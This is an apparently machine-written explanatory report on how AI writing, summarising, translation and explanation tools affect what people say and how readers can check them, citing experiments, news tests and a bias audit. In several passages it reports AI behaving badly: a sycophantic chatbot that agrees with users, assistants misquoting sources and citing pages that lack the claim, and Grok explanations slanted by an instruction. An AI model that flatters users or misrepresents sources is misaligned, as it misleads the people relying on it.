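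### Whether people write less well without the tool

The largest experiments on whether AI weakens writing skills found that it improved them, contrary to what many people expect. For *Coach not crutch* (2025), Lira, Rogers and colleagues gave 2,238 people a short lesson on clear professional writing. Some then practised by rewriting a cover letter with an AI tool, some practised alone and some didn't practise. Everyone then rewrote another letter without AI. Those who had practised with AI scored 0.38 standard deviations higher than those who had practised alone, although they had typed only about a quarter as much. The advantage was just as large the next day.

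In another of their experiments, with 2,997 people, those who practised with AI also scored higher than those who received feedback from professional editors (d = 0.20). In a further experiment, people learned as much from just reading a letter the AI had revised as from practising with it, so the benefit seems to come from seeing a good example.

The scores partly favour the AI group, because the tool rewrote letters according to the same five principles the raters used for grading. Other raters, who chose which applicant they would rather interview, saw a smaller advantage over practising alone (54% against 50%) and none over the editors' feedback. The experiments involved a single practice session straight after a lesson, which isn't how most people use a writing tool.

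Results from other tasks are less encouraging. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people solved fraction problems, and those who had an AI assistant for some of the problems later did worse without it and gave up more easily. They could type "answer?" and get the solution. Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, found that people who asked an AI for help with logic puzzles did worse once it was gone, and that their assisted scores overestimated how well they later did alone. People chose whether to ask, so those who struggled may have asked more. But the overestimate matters for monitoring, because good assisted emails are weak evidence of how well Dana can write alone.

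Brynjolfsson and colleagues were able to check this in a workplace because the AI assistant there sometimes broke down. During these outages, agents who had used the assistant for a while still finished chats faster than they had before they got it, and the gain grew with months of use. Only agents who had followed many of its suggestions improved this way. Outages were rare, so the estimates are noisy, and chat speed doesn't measure writing quality.

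None of this shows how years of AI use affect everyday writing, especially among people still learning to write. In The Hechinger Report, the researcher Meyer warns against giving AI tools too early to young children and very weak writers. The article suggests that using AI only after some thinking and drafting may work better, but researchers still need to test this.

### Whether people avoid hard conversations

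The best evidence here concerns advice from chatbots, not writing tools. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to an AI that agreed with them, one that stayed neutral, one that challenged them, or no AI. Those with an AI discussed personal dilemmas with it 12 times over three weeks.

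People given the agreeable AI were a little less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than people given the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale, d = 0.20). They did not spend less time with others, feel less understood by them or become less humble about their own views. In a separate experiment with 592 people, a single conversation with the agreeable AI left people expecting that a friend, partner or relative would take more effort to understand them (d = 0.18). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26).

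That last result comes closest to showing avoidance, but the researchers asked people what they expected and did not observe whether those people later had the conversation. They also compared a flattering AI with a neutral one, so the result isolates the effect of flattery, not of using AI at all.

Some people still have the hard conversation but enter it with more certainty. A young adult interviewed for *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* (2026) said of the moments before confronting someone, "ChatGPT agrees, and I feel more confident," though the chatbot had heard only one side. Some of the people Wan and Hwang interviewed found AI guidance useful mainly for short-term conversations, while others thought it improved their relationships by helping them express themselves clearly and understand the other person. Interviews can't show which experience is more common.

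### What to monitor after launch

Many of these effects are around 0.2 standard deviations. An operator needs roughly 400 people in each group to detect an effect that small reliably, and more if it assigns whole offices to groups instead of individuals, because colleagues tend to resemble one another. If it tests six independent measures at the usual 5% level, at least one will look significant about a quarter of the time even if nothing has changed, so a surprising result is a reason to repeat the measurement before withdrawing the tool.

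*PAUSE* (2026), a self-reflection questionnaire, has ready-made items for the last row of the table, such as whether people get an AI to write the first draft of sensitive messages and whether they have had a meaningful conversation of over 20 minutes without AI in the past week. Every row also needs a comparison with people who don't yet have the tool. The thresholds are suggestions, since no study has established how much change is too much, and an operator should set its own before launch.

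| Measure | Baseline | Change that should prompt action |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of different people's texts on the same task, written without AI | The same task before launch | Similarity rises by 0.2 standard deviations more than in the waiting group, or one cultural group moves towards another |
| Frequency of about 30 words the tool overuses, in unaided writing or in speech recorded with consent | Words with the same earlier trend that the tool doesn't favour | Most of the list rises after launch and stays high for six months |
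| Colleagues' ratings of how cooperative a person is | Ratings before launch | Ratings of people with the tool fall by 0.2 standard deviations relative to the waiting group |
| Share of messages between teams or opposing camps | The same teams or camps before launch | The share falls by a tenth more than in the waiting group |
| Quality of a short text written without AI, graded by people who don't know who has the tool | The same task before launch | Scores fall by 0.2 standard deviations relative to the waiting group |
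| Direct conversations about difficult matters, and use of AI to draft sensitive messages | The same questions before launch | Conversations become rarer while AI drafting increases |

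## Designing writing tools that keep the user in control

When monitoring shows that a tool changes what people mean or how they write, the operator has to change the tool. In the experiments on distortion, general disclaimers made no reliable difference, and reranking drafts removed only part of the distortion. The operator can also change the interface: when the AI offers text, how much it offers, how it displays changes, and what it asks the user before a message is sent.

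All of these affect how much time and effort a person needs to check an AI output against its source. For a writer, the source is what they meant to say. Checking takes Dana a few seconds if she sees her own sentence beside the new one, but it is nearly as much work as writing the email again if she has to rely on memory.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) describes five earlier studies, with 731 people in total, on whether explaining an AI's answer reduces over-reliance (accepting wrong answers). The explanations helped only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task without AI. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, relate such results to a cost-benefit view, in which people check when the effort seems worthwhile. Most of this research used tasks with a right answer, which an email rarely has, but the writer still has to decide whether checking is worth the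 effort.

### When the AI offers text

In *PEERPEN* (Kim, Gong and colleagues, 2026), 15 people used a writing tool to answer posts from distressed people on a copy of Reddit. One button drafted a complete reply, and another suggested edits to a reply the person had already begun. Those who wrote first, then asked for edits, described the work as collaboration, while several who started from the AI's draft felt more like proofreaders. One of them said, "It might be helpful if I write something first."

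Writing a first draft takes the effort that people hoped to avoid. Eight of the 15 mainly read such forums without replying, and said this was because they were uncomfortable writing supportive messages. One of these eight, who feared saying the wrong thing, called the AI's draft a "launch pad". A tool that required users to write the first draft might therefore deter some people from replying. Asking for a few keywords would be a compromise, but Röttger and colleagues found more distortion when the AI worked from bullet points than from a full paragraph.

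The interviews show how people felt, but not whether their replies said what they meant. An older study of argumentative and creative writing is consistent with them. *Content-Driven Local Response* (Zindulka, Lehmann and colleagues, 2025) reports that all the negative effects that study identified arose when ChatGPT wrote the first draft.

Autocomplete that fills every pause can steer what people write about, so a tool might wait until the user asks before suggesting text. Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026) recommend this in *Who Owns the Text?* and built an editor that works this way, though they note that people may forget help is available. Everyone who had AI help in their experiment had to ask for it, so the experiment couldn't test whether asking made a difference.

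### How much the AI offers

*Comparing Sentence-Level Suggestions to Message-Level Suggestions in AI-Mediated Communication* (2023) tested both kinds of suggestion with the models available at the time. Whole-message suggestions made people faster. Sentence suggestions saved no significant time, partly because people spent time choosing among them. However, participants wrote about half of the final text themselves with sentence suggestions, compared with almost a quarter with whole-message suggestions.

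In a newer comparison by Zindulka and colleagues, 126 people each answered nine emails on their phones. They wrote three without AI and three with a tool that generated a whole reply, much as Gmail and Outlook do. For the other three, they could tap a sentence in the incoming email and respond to it there. The AI then offered six short answers, two accepting, two declining and two neutral. The researchers built in this mix because the model, Llama 3 8B, otherwise tended to generate positive answers. People could also ask the AI to improve the complete reply.

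Before each email, participants read a briefing with facts to take into account, such as a date when they weren't free. The AI did not see the briefing.

| | No AI | Sentence by sentence | Whole reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per email | 3.20 minutes | 2.95 minutes | 2.03 minutes |
| Average length | 303 characters | 483 characters | 536 characters |
| Emails that missed a key fact | 13% | 23% | 18% |
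| Participants who liked it best | 4% | 44% | 49% |

Smaller suggestions didn't make the emails more accurate. The sentence design did worst, perhaps because suggestions appeared as soon as someone tapped a sentence. Participants had given the AI no instructions for 80% of the suggestions they accepted, and they left 92% of accepted suggestions unedited.

The input people gave the AI mattered more than the size of its suggestions. When they let it write a full reply without any input, 49% of the emails missed a key fact. People chose whether to give input, so part of this may reflect haste, and a poor reply had no consequences for them. Llama 3 8B is a small model by current standards, but a stronger one would still have to guess the writer's plans, such as a date it can't look up. A tool could prompt users for a few words about their answer before it generates anything, though this would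 mean some extra typing.

Short suggestions can also make up a substantial share of a text. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, 176 people wrote an email without AI, then a project proposal and a cover letter with GPT-4o, in varying order. The AI suggested at most one sentence at a time, but it supplied about 30% of the assisted text. People found the assisted tasks less demanding by about 0.9 points on a seven-point scale, but their sense of ownership was 1.03 points lower for the proposal and 0.85 lower for the cover letter. Because the task changed along with the AI help, the AI may not account for the whole difference. However, a cover letter is usually more personal than a business email, so the type of text seems unlikely to explain why it felt less like the writer's own.

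*Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms* (2025), a research review, cites a study in which next-paragraph suggestions improved the quality of the text, but longer completions lowered writers' satisfaction because they undermined their independence. Welzel and Vincent gave 47 people either a complete AI answer or only key points and a structure. People reused more of the AI's text when they got a complete answer. However, the complete answers came with an analysis task and the key points with a creative one, so the tasks may explain the difference.

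### Comments instead of drafts

An AI can also leave all the writing to the user and only comment on it. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 198 people write two emails unaided, one about a wrong delivery and one about noisy neighbours. GPT-5.4 mini then commented on clarity, tone and missing points, under instructions not to write or rewrite anything. After at least two rounds of comments, another AI model's grades for the emails had risen by an average of 0.3 points on a five-point scale. No group revised without comments, so some of the gain may come from revising alone.

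The researchers also varied how frank the AI was. People added about 15 words to their emails after comments from the frank version, which put accuracy above agreement, and about 7 after comments from a mildly flattering one. The final emails were equally good. In a separate study, 200 people discussed contested topics with the same versions of the AI and rated the frank one as less respectful and less satisfying. Users may therefore like a frank writing coach less, although these ratings come from policy debates, where the AI was challenging people's opinions rather than their writing.

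Comments keep the AI's wording out of the message, but they save less work than drafts because writers have to find their own words. Comments can still influence what the writer decides to say. Their placement may also matter. *AnchoredAI* (2025) reports that attaching comments to the passages they concern improves writers' sense of agency and ownership.

### How the tool shows changes

Marked edits show the old words struck through beside the new ones, so the writer can go straight to what changed. In Dana's email, "unless" would appear crossed out, whereas a clean replacement would show only the finished text without it.

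In PeerPen, each edit had its own button, so people could accept a warmer opening and ignore new advice further down. Participants valued this, but the markup caused problems:

- One participant didn't understand the red and green text until an interviewer explained it.
- Five found it unclear where an added sentence would go. The tool inserted it at the cursor without marking the place.
- Four suggested highlighting the part of their draft that each edit would change.
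- The tool did not explain why it proposed an edit, so people had to work out the reason themselves.

Kim and colleagues also asked people to rate the revised replies on a scale from 1 to 5. The replies scored 4.33 for keeping the original content and 4.22 for keeping the style. The ratings varied widely, which suggests that some revisions differed greatly from what the person had written.

People can approve marked edits without much thought. The "improve" feature in the study by Zindulka and colleagues showed its edits like tracked changes in a word processor, but users had to accept or discard them all together. They used it on 287 emails and accepted a new version for 274 of them. Many of the edits were probably harmless, since the feature corrected grammar and added greetings. But when users have to accept every edit at once, they can also approve one that changes what they promised.

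None of these studies tested whether people catch more errors when edits are marked than when the new text simply replaces the old. The case for marking is that edits take less effort to check, but that advantage shrinks when the AI rewords every sentence, because then the whole message is marked. A tool could avoid this by making as few edits as possible and listing changes to promises, conditions, dates and amounts separately from changes to style.

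Most marks that identify AI text vanish once the user accepts it. In the editor built by Zhang and colleagues, suggestions were grey and turned black when accepted, so nobody could then tell them from the writer's own words. The researchers propose lasting marks and a meter that shows how much of a draft came from the AI. Welzel and Vincent built an interface with live measures of how much AI text the writer had reused. In a trial with four students, it seemed to make them more aware of what they had reused, though such measures can't show whether that text is correct.

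### What happens before sending

Many tools show a preview of the AI's text and a button to accept it. The preview lets people check the text but gives them no particular reason to. In the phone experiment, the whole-reply tool displayed its text before users accepted it and again before they sent it, but users still sent 78% of the emails without editing the AI's draft.

Cognitive forcing, a stronger measure, makes people think before they can continue, for example by having them give their own answer before they see the AI's. In a 2021 decision-making experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, forcing reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but people often found the most effective designs the most frustrating. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence.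 The designs failed particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested these functions in AI-assisted writing. They showed 214 people GPT-4o's plans and drafts for five tasks, such as summarising a news article, and planted an error in three of the plans and the drafts based on them. After a first look, one group only had to click "Proceed". A second group had to say what the AI had assumed in one step of its plan. A third had to pick the most important step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed, and a fourth had to do both. Everyone then gave written feedback on the AI's work.

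People who considered the AI's assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and people who considered the what-if question accepted the most. These two groups differed clearly from each other, but neither differed clearly from the group that just clicked "Proceed". The experiment shows that the choice of question matters, but not that asking a question is better than asking none. Participants rated the what-if question as more helpful, so an operator that relied on user ratings would have picked the less effective design.

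The result in favour of the assumptions question is uncertain. In a second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the group with the assumptions question had lower odds of giving accurate feedback than the group without a question (odds ratio 0.45). This analysis also reverses which tasks people found hard, so it may contain a coding error.

Ghosh and colleagues asked their questions after people had seen the draft, and the questions had no right answers. An email tool could ask something more concrete before it shows its version, such as "Are you agreeing to do the Friday report?" Dana would tap "yes", "no" or "only if". The tool would then show her answer next to the sentence about the report, and she would judge whether they match. This is much quicker than rereading the message and checking it against her memory. She should make the comparison herself, because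 Kaliutau found that AI judges often approved altered sentences in reworded text.

This design is untested, and people might learn to tap through a question that appears on every email. A tool could show it only for messages that contain a promise, a refusal, a date or an amount. An agent that sends messages by itself needs further controls, since its user may not be there to answer.

### Feeling in control and being in control

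In the phone experiment, participants rated the statement "I was in control of the content of my reply" after each email. They felt less in control with either AI tool than without AI, and the two tools scored about equally. But when participants explained which tool they liked best, 29% of the comments favouring the sentence design mentioned control, compared with 8% of those favouring whole replies. Emails written with the sentence design also missed a key fact most often.

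Psychological ownership, the feeling that a text is "mine", is a separate measure. Zhang and colleagues averaged seven-point ratings of personal ownership, responsibility, personal connection and emotional connection to the text. Half of their participants, chosen at random, received suggestions that imitated a sample of their own writing. This raised ownership by 0.43 points, but it also raised the share of AI text by about five percentage points. Imitating a writer's voice may be worthwhile for its own sake, but greater ownership is not evidence that people checked the text more carefully.

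*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that over-reliance is a behavior, not a feeling or attitude. Measuring actual control therefore requires messages in which the experimenter knows what the writer wants to say. The experimenter gives people the facts and the position they should express, plants changes of meaning in some of the AI's drafts, and measures the share of those changes that people correct, called the catch rate.

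Suppose 100 of 200 drafts contain a planted change. With one design, users correct 35 of them and rate their control at 6 out of 7. With another, they correct 70 and rate it at 5. The second design gives them more control, although they feel less of it. The experimenter also has to count how often users needlessly correct the other 100 drafts, because a design that made users reject everything would catch every planted change. The time per message shows how much time the extra corrections take.

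Another behaviour worth measuring is whether people use the tool when they should. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the AI on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents respectively. If the AI's success rate had stayed the same, the chance would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents. People noticed the errors but lowered their bids by much less than the errors seemed to justify. They also had to write the instructions for the AI, so their bids may have been low partly because they doubted their own skill.

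### One email in two designs

Suppose Dana's manager writes, "Can you take on the Friday report? And is the client call still at three?" The call has moved to four. Dana drafts, "I can't take on the Friday report unless someone covers my client call," and forgets to answer the question about the time.

In the weak design, she presses the friendly button. A window covers her manager's email, and a clean text replaces her draft: "Happy to help with the Friday report! It would be great if someone could cover my client call at three." A send button appears below it.

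In the strong design, the email from Dana's manager stays on the screen while she replies. She taps each question in it and types her answer, such as "only if someone covers my client call" or "moved to four". When she asks for a friendlier version, the tool keeps her words and marks each of its edits. Before she sends the reply, the tool shows her answer about the report next to the sentence in the draft that covers it.

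| What the AI might change | What Dana can detect in the weak design | What she can detect in the strong design |
|---|---|---|
| Her refusal becomes an offer | The change, if she remembers her own wording | The change, from the marked edit and from her answer about the report |
| Her condition becomes a wish | The change, if she remembers writing "unless" | The change, because "unless" is crossed out |
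| The call is at the wrong time | The error, if she thinks to check a detail she never typed | The error, because she typed "four" and any change to it is marked |
| The tone is warmer | The new tone, but she can't keep it and reject the rest | Each friendlier phrase, which she can accept separately |
| Her manager finds her more easygoing than she is | Nothing | Nothing |

The strong design takes longer. In the phone experiment, answering sentence by sentence saved about 15 seconds per email compared with typing, a difference that may be due to chance, while generating a whole reply saved about 70. Marking edits and asking a question would reduce the saving further. The extra time would be wasted on a message like "Thanks, see you at noon", so an operator could keep the quick version for such messages and use the slower one when a message commits the writer to something.

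## Helping readers check summaries, translations and explanations

Even if Dana sends exactly what she means, her manager may read it through another tool. Suppose she writes, "I can't take on the Friday report unless someone covers my client call," and the manager's mail program summarizes this as "Dana can't take on the Friday report." Every word is accurate, but the summary leaves out her condition. The manager, who could easily have found someone to cover the call, gives the report to somebody else.

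Dana knew what she meant before any tool changed her words, but her manager has only the summary, which doesn't show that a condition was left out. The manager can find the condition only by opening the email, and then the summary has saved no time. Opening the original doesn't help readers of a translation who don't know the original language. An explanation adds material that was never in the message, so readers can't judge from the message alone whether the explanation is fair.

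### Error rates in AI summaries

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, is one of the largest tests of how AI assistants report the news. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 questions, such as "Why did the US bomb Yemen?" Their journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Sourcing was the most common problem (31% of answers), followed by accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%).

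Many of the errors were small changes in wording. Gemini wrote that a new UK law would make it illegal to buy disposable vapes, when the law banned selling and supplying them. Perplexity turned a union leader's "savage pay cuts" into "drastic pay reductions" and kept the quotation marks. Of the answers with direct quotes, 12% had significant problems with those quotes.

A reader new to the subject would find nothing suspicious in these answers. Other errors were easier to spot. Copilot, for example, named Francis as the current pope but also said he had died in April. Readers can also take some warning from the topic. 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had significant problems other than sourcing, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

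These figures don't give the error rate for a digest of one email, because the assistants had to find and combine several sources. The testers also asked them to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible, which may have prompted some of Gemini's false attributions. The broadcasters have a stake in the result, because they want more control over how AI companies use their work. The assistants were improving, too. In the BBC's own ratings, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37% in about six months, although the two rounds used different versions of some products.

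More recent tests have had mixed results. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the UK fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and analysed their answers to 22 of them. Many answers were accurate, but several chatbots presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) describes a test by NPR and NewsGuard using false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Chatbots mostly debunked the stories, but the AI summaries above search results did worse.

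Summaries written by people also leave things out. Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, had GPT-4 and family doctors each summarise 70 invented patient records in about 100 words. Other doctors, who could see the full records, rated the human summaries slightly higher (7.39 against 7.00 out of 10). They found more padding in the AI summaries but fewer important omissions. They also found 11 cases of inaccuracy in the AI summaries and 12 in the human ones. The raters guessed correctly whether a person or an AI had written a summary about 90% of the time, so their views on AI may have influenced their ratings.

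The experiment also shows how time-consuming it is to check for omissions. The doctors who wrote summaries needed a median of seven minutes just to read and absorb a record. A doctor with a ten-minute appointment can't read the record to check a summary and still benefit from the summary.

### Apple's news notifications

Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features on Apple devices, condenses several notifications from one app into a sentence. In December 2024 it produced a false alert under the BBC's name that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. The BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* reports that the BBC complained that month, and that in January Apple promised an update that would make clear when AI had written a summary. Publishers and press groups objected that a label wasn't enough.

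MacRumors' *iOS 18.3 Temporarily Removes Notification Summaries for News* reported on 16 January 2025 that Apple had given way and switched the summaries off for news apps. Other apps kept the summaries, which appeared in italics. heise online's *AI summaries reactivated* reports that news summaries later returned in a test version of iOS 26.

The BBC knew what it had published, and the false headline reached many people, so the error soon came to light. A summary of a private message usually has one reader, and the sender never sees it. The blog post *Notification Summary Miscues* (One Foot Tsunami, 2025) describes an email about a $4.27 order for a used book that was summarized as a "$427 order". That error is easy to spot, but a change from $40 to $47 might not be. Italics show that an AI wrote the text but don't show which words might be wrong.

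Researchers can look for such errors by writing test messages themselves. For *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026), the non-profit AI Forensics ran texts through Apple's model, including 900 in which a statement could apply to either of two people. The model linked the statement to one of them without basis 15% of the time, and 72% of these invented links followed a stereotype. In one case described in The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted*, the original said that one of two clients had tested positive, and the summary said it was the gay client.

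The group wrote these texts to be ambiguous, so the rate in ordinary messages is probably much lower. But a Google model about a third the size made such inventions only 6% of the time, so Apple's rate isn't inevitable for a small model. The Decoder points out that switching off news summaries did nothing about this problem, because summaries of personal messages stayed on.

In another test, the group wrote 200 news stories, each in four versions that differed in the main character's ethnicity, and had the model summarise every version ten times. The summaries mentioned ethnicity for 53% of white characters and 89% of Asian ones. Each summary might be accurate by itself, and the bias appears only when someone compares thousands of them.

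### Links from each claim to its source

A link lets a reader check one claim without reading everything, but only if it leads to a real page that the reader can open and that supports the claim. In the study by the EBU and BBC, Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers. All the assistants cited pages that didn't contain the claim, some assistants made up addresses, and some real pages were behind paywalls. Perplexity attached nine articles by the Belgian broadcaster VRT to an answer about renaming the Gulf of Mexico, but the answer referred to only three. The others included articles on first-class train seats and a mumps outbreak. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* compared eight AI search engines and concluded that all were bad at citing news.

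Only one in four ChatGPT users say they click the links in its answers, according to the comment piece *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026). Another comment piece, *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026), reports a survey in which trust in AI answers depended on the news brands they cited. If both findings hold, citing a familiar news brand can make a claim more credible to people who never check whether the source supports it.

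Links should work better for private messages, because the tool already has the original and can point to the exact sentence. Suppose it summarizes a class chat of 60 messages as "The trip is on Friday. The bus leaves at eight. Children need a packed lunch." A parent can tap each sentence to see the message it came from, and confirm all three in a few seconds. But the chat also contained the message "If it rains, we'll go on Monday instead." The summary omits this and has no link to it, so a parent can check every link and still miss it.

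To expose omissions, the tool would have to show the original chat and mark the messages that the summary left out. Most of these would be messages like "Thanks!", so the tool could list only those that mention a date, an amount or a condition. This would shorten the check, but a parent would then depend on the tool to detect conditions, and it has already missed one when writing the summary. Researchers could test the idea by planting such messages in chats and counting how many parents find them.

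### Translations the sender can't read

A nurse who doesn't know Spanish may use a translation program to text a patient who doesn't know English. Neither of them can read both the message and its translation. Two kinds of tool let the nurse partly check the translation.

Back-translation translates the Spanish text back into English so that the nurse can compare it with the original. Quality estimation uses a program to predict how good a human judge would consider the translation, usually as a score. The program needs only the original and the translation, not a correct translation for comparison.

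These invented examples show what back-translation can and can't do. "Hold", in the second and third rows, is medical shorthand for "don't take".

| The nurse writes | The patient receives | What it means | Back-translation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not take ibuprofen with this medicine | Tome ibuprofeno con este medicamento | Take ibuprofen with this medicine | Take ibuprofen with this medicine | The nurse sees that "not" is missing |
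| Hold your blood thinner tonight | Mantenga su anticoagulante esta noche | Keep taking your blood thinner tonight | Hold your blood thinner tonight | The nurse approves a dangerous error |
| Hold your blood thinner tonight | Suspenda su anticoagulante esta noche | Stop your blood thinner tonight | Suspend your blood thinner tonight | The nurse may reject a correct translation |

Back-translation exposes the missing "not" because the word is still missing when the Spanish is translated back into English. It hides the second error because "mantener" can also mean "hold", as in holding a position. The program translates "hold" into the wrong Spanish word, then translates that word back into "hold". The nurse would have seen the mistake if the word had come back as "keep", so detection depends partly on luck. A program may also fix clumsy or rude Spanish when translating it back into English,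 in which case the nurse never learns how the message sounded.

A quality estimate is more useful for finding garbled or half-translated sentences. It can easily miss one wrong word in a fluent sentence, much as Kaliutau's AI judges approved altered claims in English. Even when the score is low, the nurse can't tell from it what is wrong.

Experiments with people who can't read the translation suggest that quality estimates and back-translation complement each other. In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (2023), Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues asked physicians to decide whether to give patients machine-translated discharge instructions from an emergency department. Quality estimates helped physicians judge when to rely on a translation, but often missed clinically harmful errors. Back-translation helped physicians find more of these errors.

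But back-translation can reassure people without good reason. *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality* (Zouhar, Novák and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment with English speakers writing for Czech and Estonian readers. Back-translation raised confidence in the translations but did not improve them. The physicians may have benefited more from back-translation because they were looking for harm. Both experiments used older translation systems. Newer ones make fewer obvious mistakes, so a larger share of the remaining errors may be the kind that back-translation hides.

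The nurse can prevent the error with "hold" by writing "Do not take your blood thinner tonight". Using a different program to translate the text back makes it less likely that both translations share a mistake. The nurse can also ask the patient to describe what they will do tonight. If the patient answers "I'll take my pill at nine as usual", the instruction has failed, regardless of the scores. For critical instructions, a qualified translator is safer still, and some laws require one to review the text.

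### The audit of "Explain this post"

The social network X has a feature that uses its AI model, Grok, to explain other people's posts. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested whether the feature treats both sides of the abortion debate alike. They chose 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts that were still online, each from a different account. They put each post's address into X's published instructions for the feature and sent these to Grok with web search and X search switched on. They collected five responses to each post, each containing three one-sentence claims, and GPT-5.4 labelled the resulting 1,170 claims as supporting abortion, opposing it or neutral.

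Under pro-choice posts, 35% of the claims supported the author's side and 10% opposed it. Under pro-life posts, most claims supported the author's side and only 4% opposed it. The researchers summarised the imbalance in two numbers:

support bias = share of pro-life claims under pro-life posts − share of pro-choice claims under pro-choice posts

opposition bias = share of pro-life claims under pro-choice posts − share of pro-choice claims under pro-life posts

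An even-handed tool would score about zero on both support bias and opposition bias, whether it usually agreed with posts or usually challenged them. After allowing for repeated responses to the same post, the researchers estimated a support bias of 0.24 (95% interval 0.09 to 0.38) and an opposition bias of 0.04 (0.01 to 0.08). The support bias means that Grok's claims agreed with pro-life authors about 24 percentage points more often than with pro-choice ones.

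This result could arise simply because the pro-life posts happened to make more statements for which Grok could find support. So the researchers ran the same posts again, removing one of the four guidelines in X's instructions each time. The guideline about including only relevant context made claims more neutral, and the one about scientific studies made them less so. Only the guideline asking for "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary" clearly increased both biases. "Based" is internet slang for holding an opinion without caring who disapproves.

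Including this line raised the support bias by 0.20 (0.11 to 0.28) and the opposition bias by 0.05 (0.02 to 0.08). Without it, neither bias was distinguishable from zero. The line ends with an instruction for Grok to "remain objective", which evidently didn't prevent the slant.

Because the posts stayed the same, differences between them can't explain the change. This makes the evidence about the guideline stronger than that from the first comparison. The evidence doesn't show which words in the line caused the slant, whether X intended it, or whether the claims were false. Under the labelling instructions, a statistic that favours one side counts as a stance, so Grok could have produced the bias by selecting true facts. The posts date from 2016 and cover one topic, and other topics might show a different slant or none.

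To repeat the audit, an outsider needs:

1. The exact instructions. Without them, an auditor can still compare explanations of posts from both sides, but can't remove a line to find the cause.
2. Automated access to the same model, with the same settings and search tools. The full instructions and the four shortened versions required 1,950 responses in total.
3. A balanced set of posts whose stance people have already labelled.
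4. A reliable way to label the claims. GPT-5.4 worked from 15 examples, but one of the five anti-abortion examples appeared twice. People should label a sample too, so that the auditor can see whether the AI judge favours one side.
5. A record of the model version and the date, because the model, the instructions and the search results can all change.

Only X can confirm that its users get the published instructions and the tested model. An operator that wants outsiders to trust such an audit could publish a dated record of every change to its instructions and keep old model versions available for testing.

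### What readers can check and what they can't

Readers can check individual claims, but checking everything would use up the time the tool saves. It makes sense to open the original before taking a step that is hard to undo, such as paying a bill or, for Dana's manager, reassigning the report. Operators can help by keeping the original one tap away. The operator or an auditor has to measure slant and error rates, because these show up only across many messages.

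| Problem | What a reader can do | What takes an operator or auditor |
|---|---|---|
| A false claim in a summary | Open the passage it links to | Measure how often such claims occur, and for which kinds of message |
| A missing condition | Read the original | Put known conditions into test messages and count how many summaries keep them |
| A mistranslated instruction | Tell the sender what they plan to do | Have bilingual reviewers check a sample, including messages that passed back-translation |
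| A one-sided explanation | Look up its claims and search for what it leaves out | Compare explanations of posts from both sides, then remove instructions one at a time |
| Different treatment of different groups | Very little, because each summary may be accurate | Change only the group in a text and compare the summaries |
| Answers that vary from day to day | Ask again later | Ask the same questions daily for weeks |

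## Checking AI drafts in medical and police work

Doctors and police officers who sign AI drafts can check them better than a nurse can check a translation into a language she can't read, because they know their field and can go back to the patient's message or the body-camera recording. They often took part in the conversation the draft describes. But they use the drafts to save time, and a fluent draft makes automation bias more likely.

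### Replies to patients

Many US hospitals let patients write to their doctors through an online portal. If the hospital has turned on AI drafting, a language model drafts a reply, usually within a minute, and the doctor can start from that draft or write a reply from scratch.

Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, tested AI-drafted replies at UC San Diego Health in mid-2023. Of the 52 physicians who volunteered, a randomly chosen half got the drafts at once and the rest three weeks later. Another 70 physicians who had not volunteered were a further comparison group. Across 10,679 replies, the drafts increased the time physicians spent reading before replying by 21.8% (95% confidence interval 5% to 41%) and made the replies 17.9% longer. Writing time did not clearly change.

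Median reading time in the first group rose by only five seconds, from 26 to 31, and five seconds is barely enough to skim a 100-word draft. Physicians may also have checked the drafts while editing, which was counted as writing time.

Some physicians clearly did check the drafts. One draft said a patient with elbow pain might need an X-ray or physical therapy. The physician kept only the opening sentence, about the patient's knee, and explained that an X-ray was unlikely to show much unless there had been a recent injury. Another draft offered to prescribe the dose the pharmacy had in stock, but the physician instead raised concerns about its strength and side effects. The researchers published these replies as illustrations, so they don't show how often physicians made such corrections.

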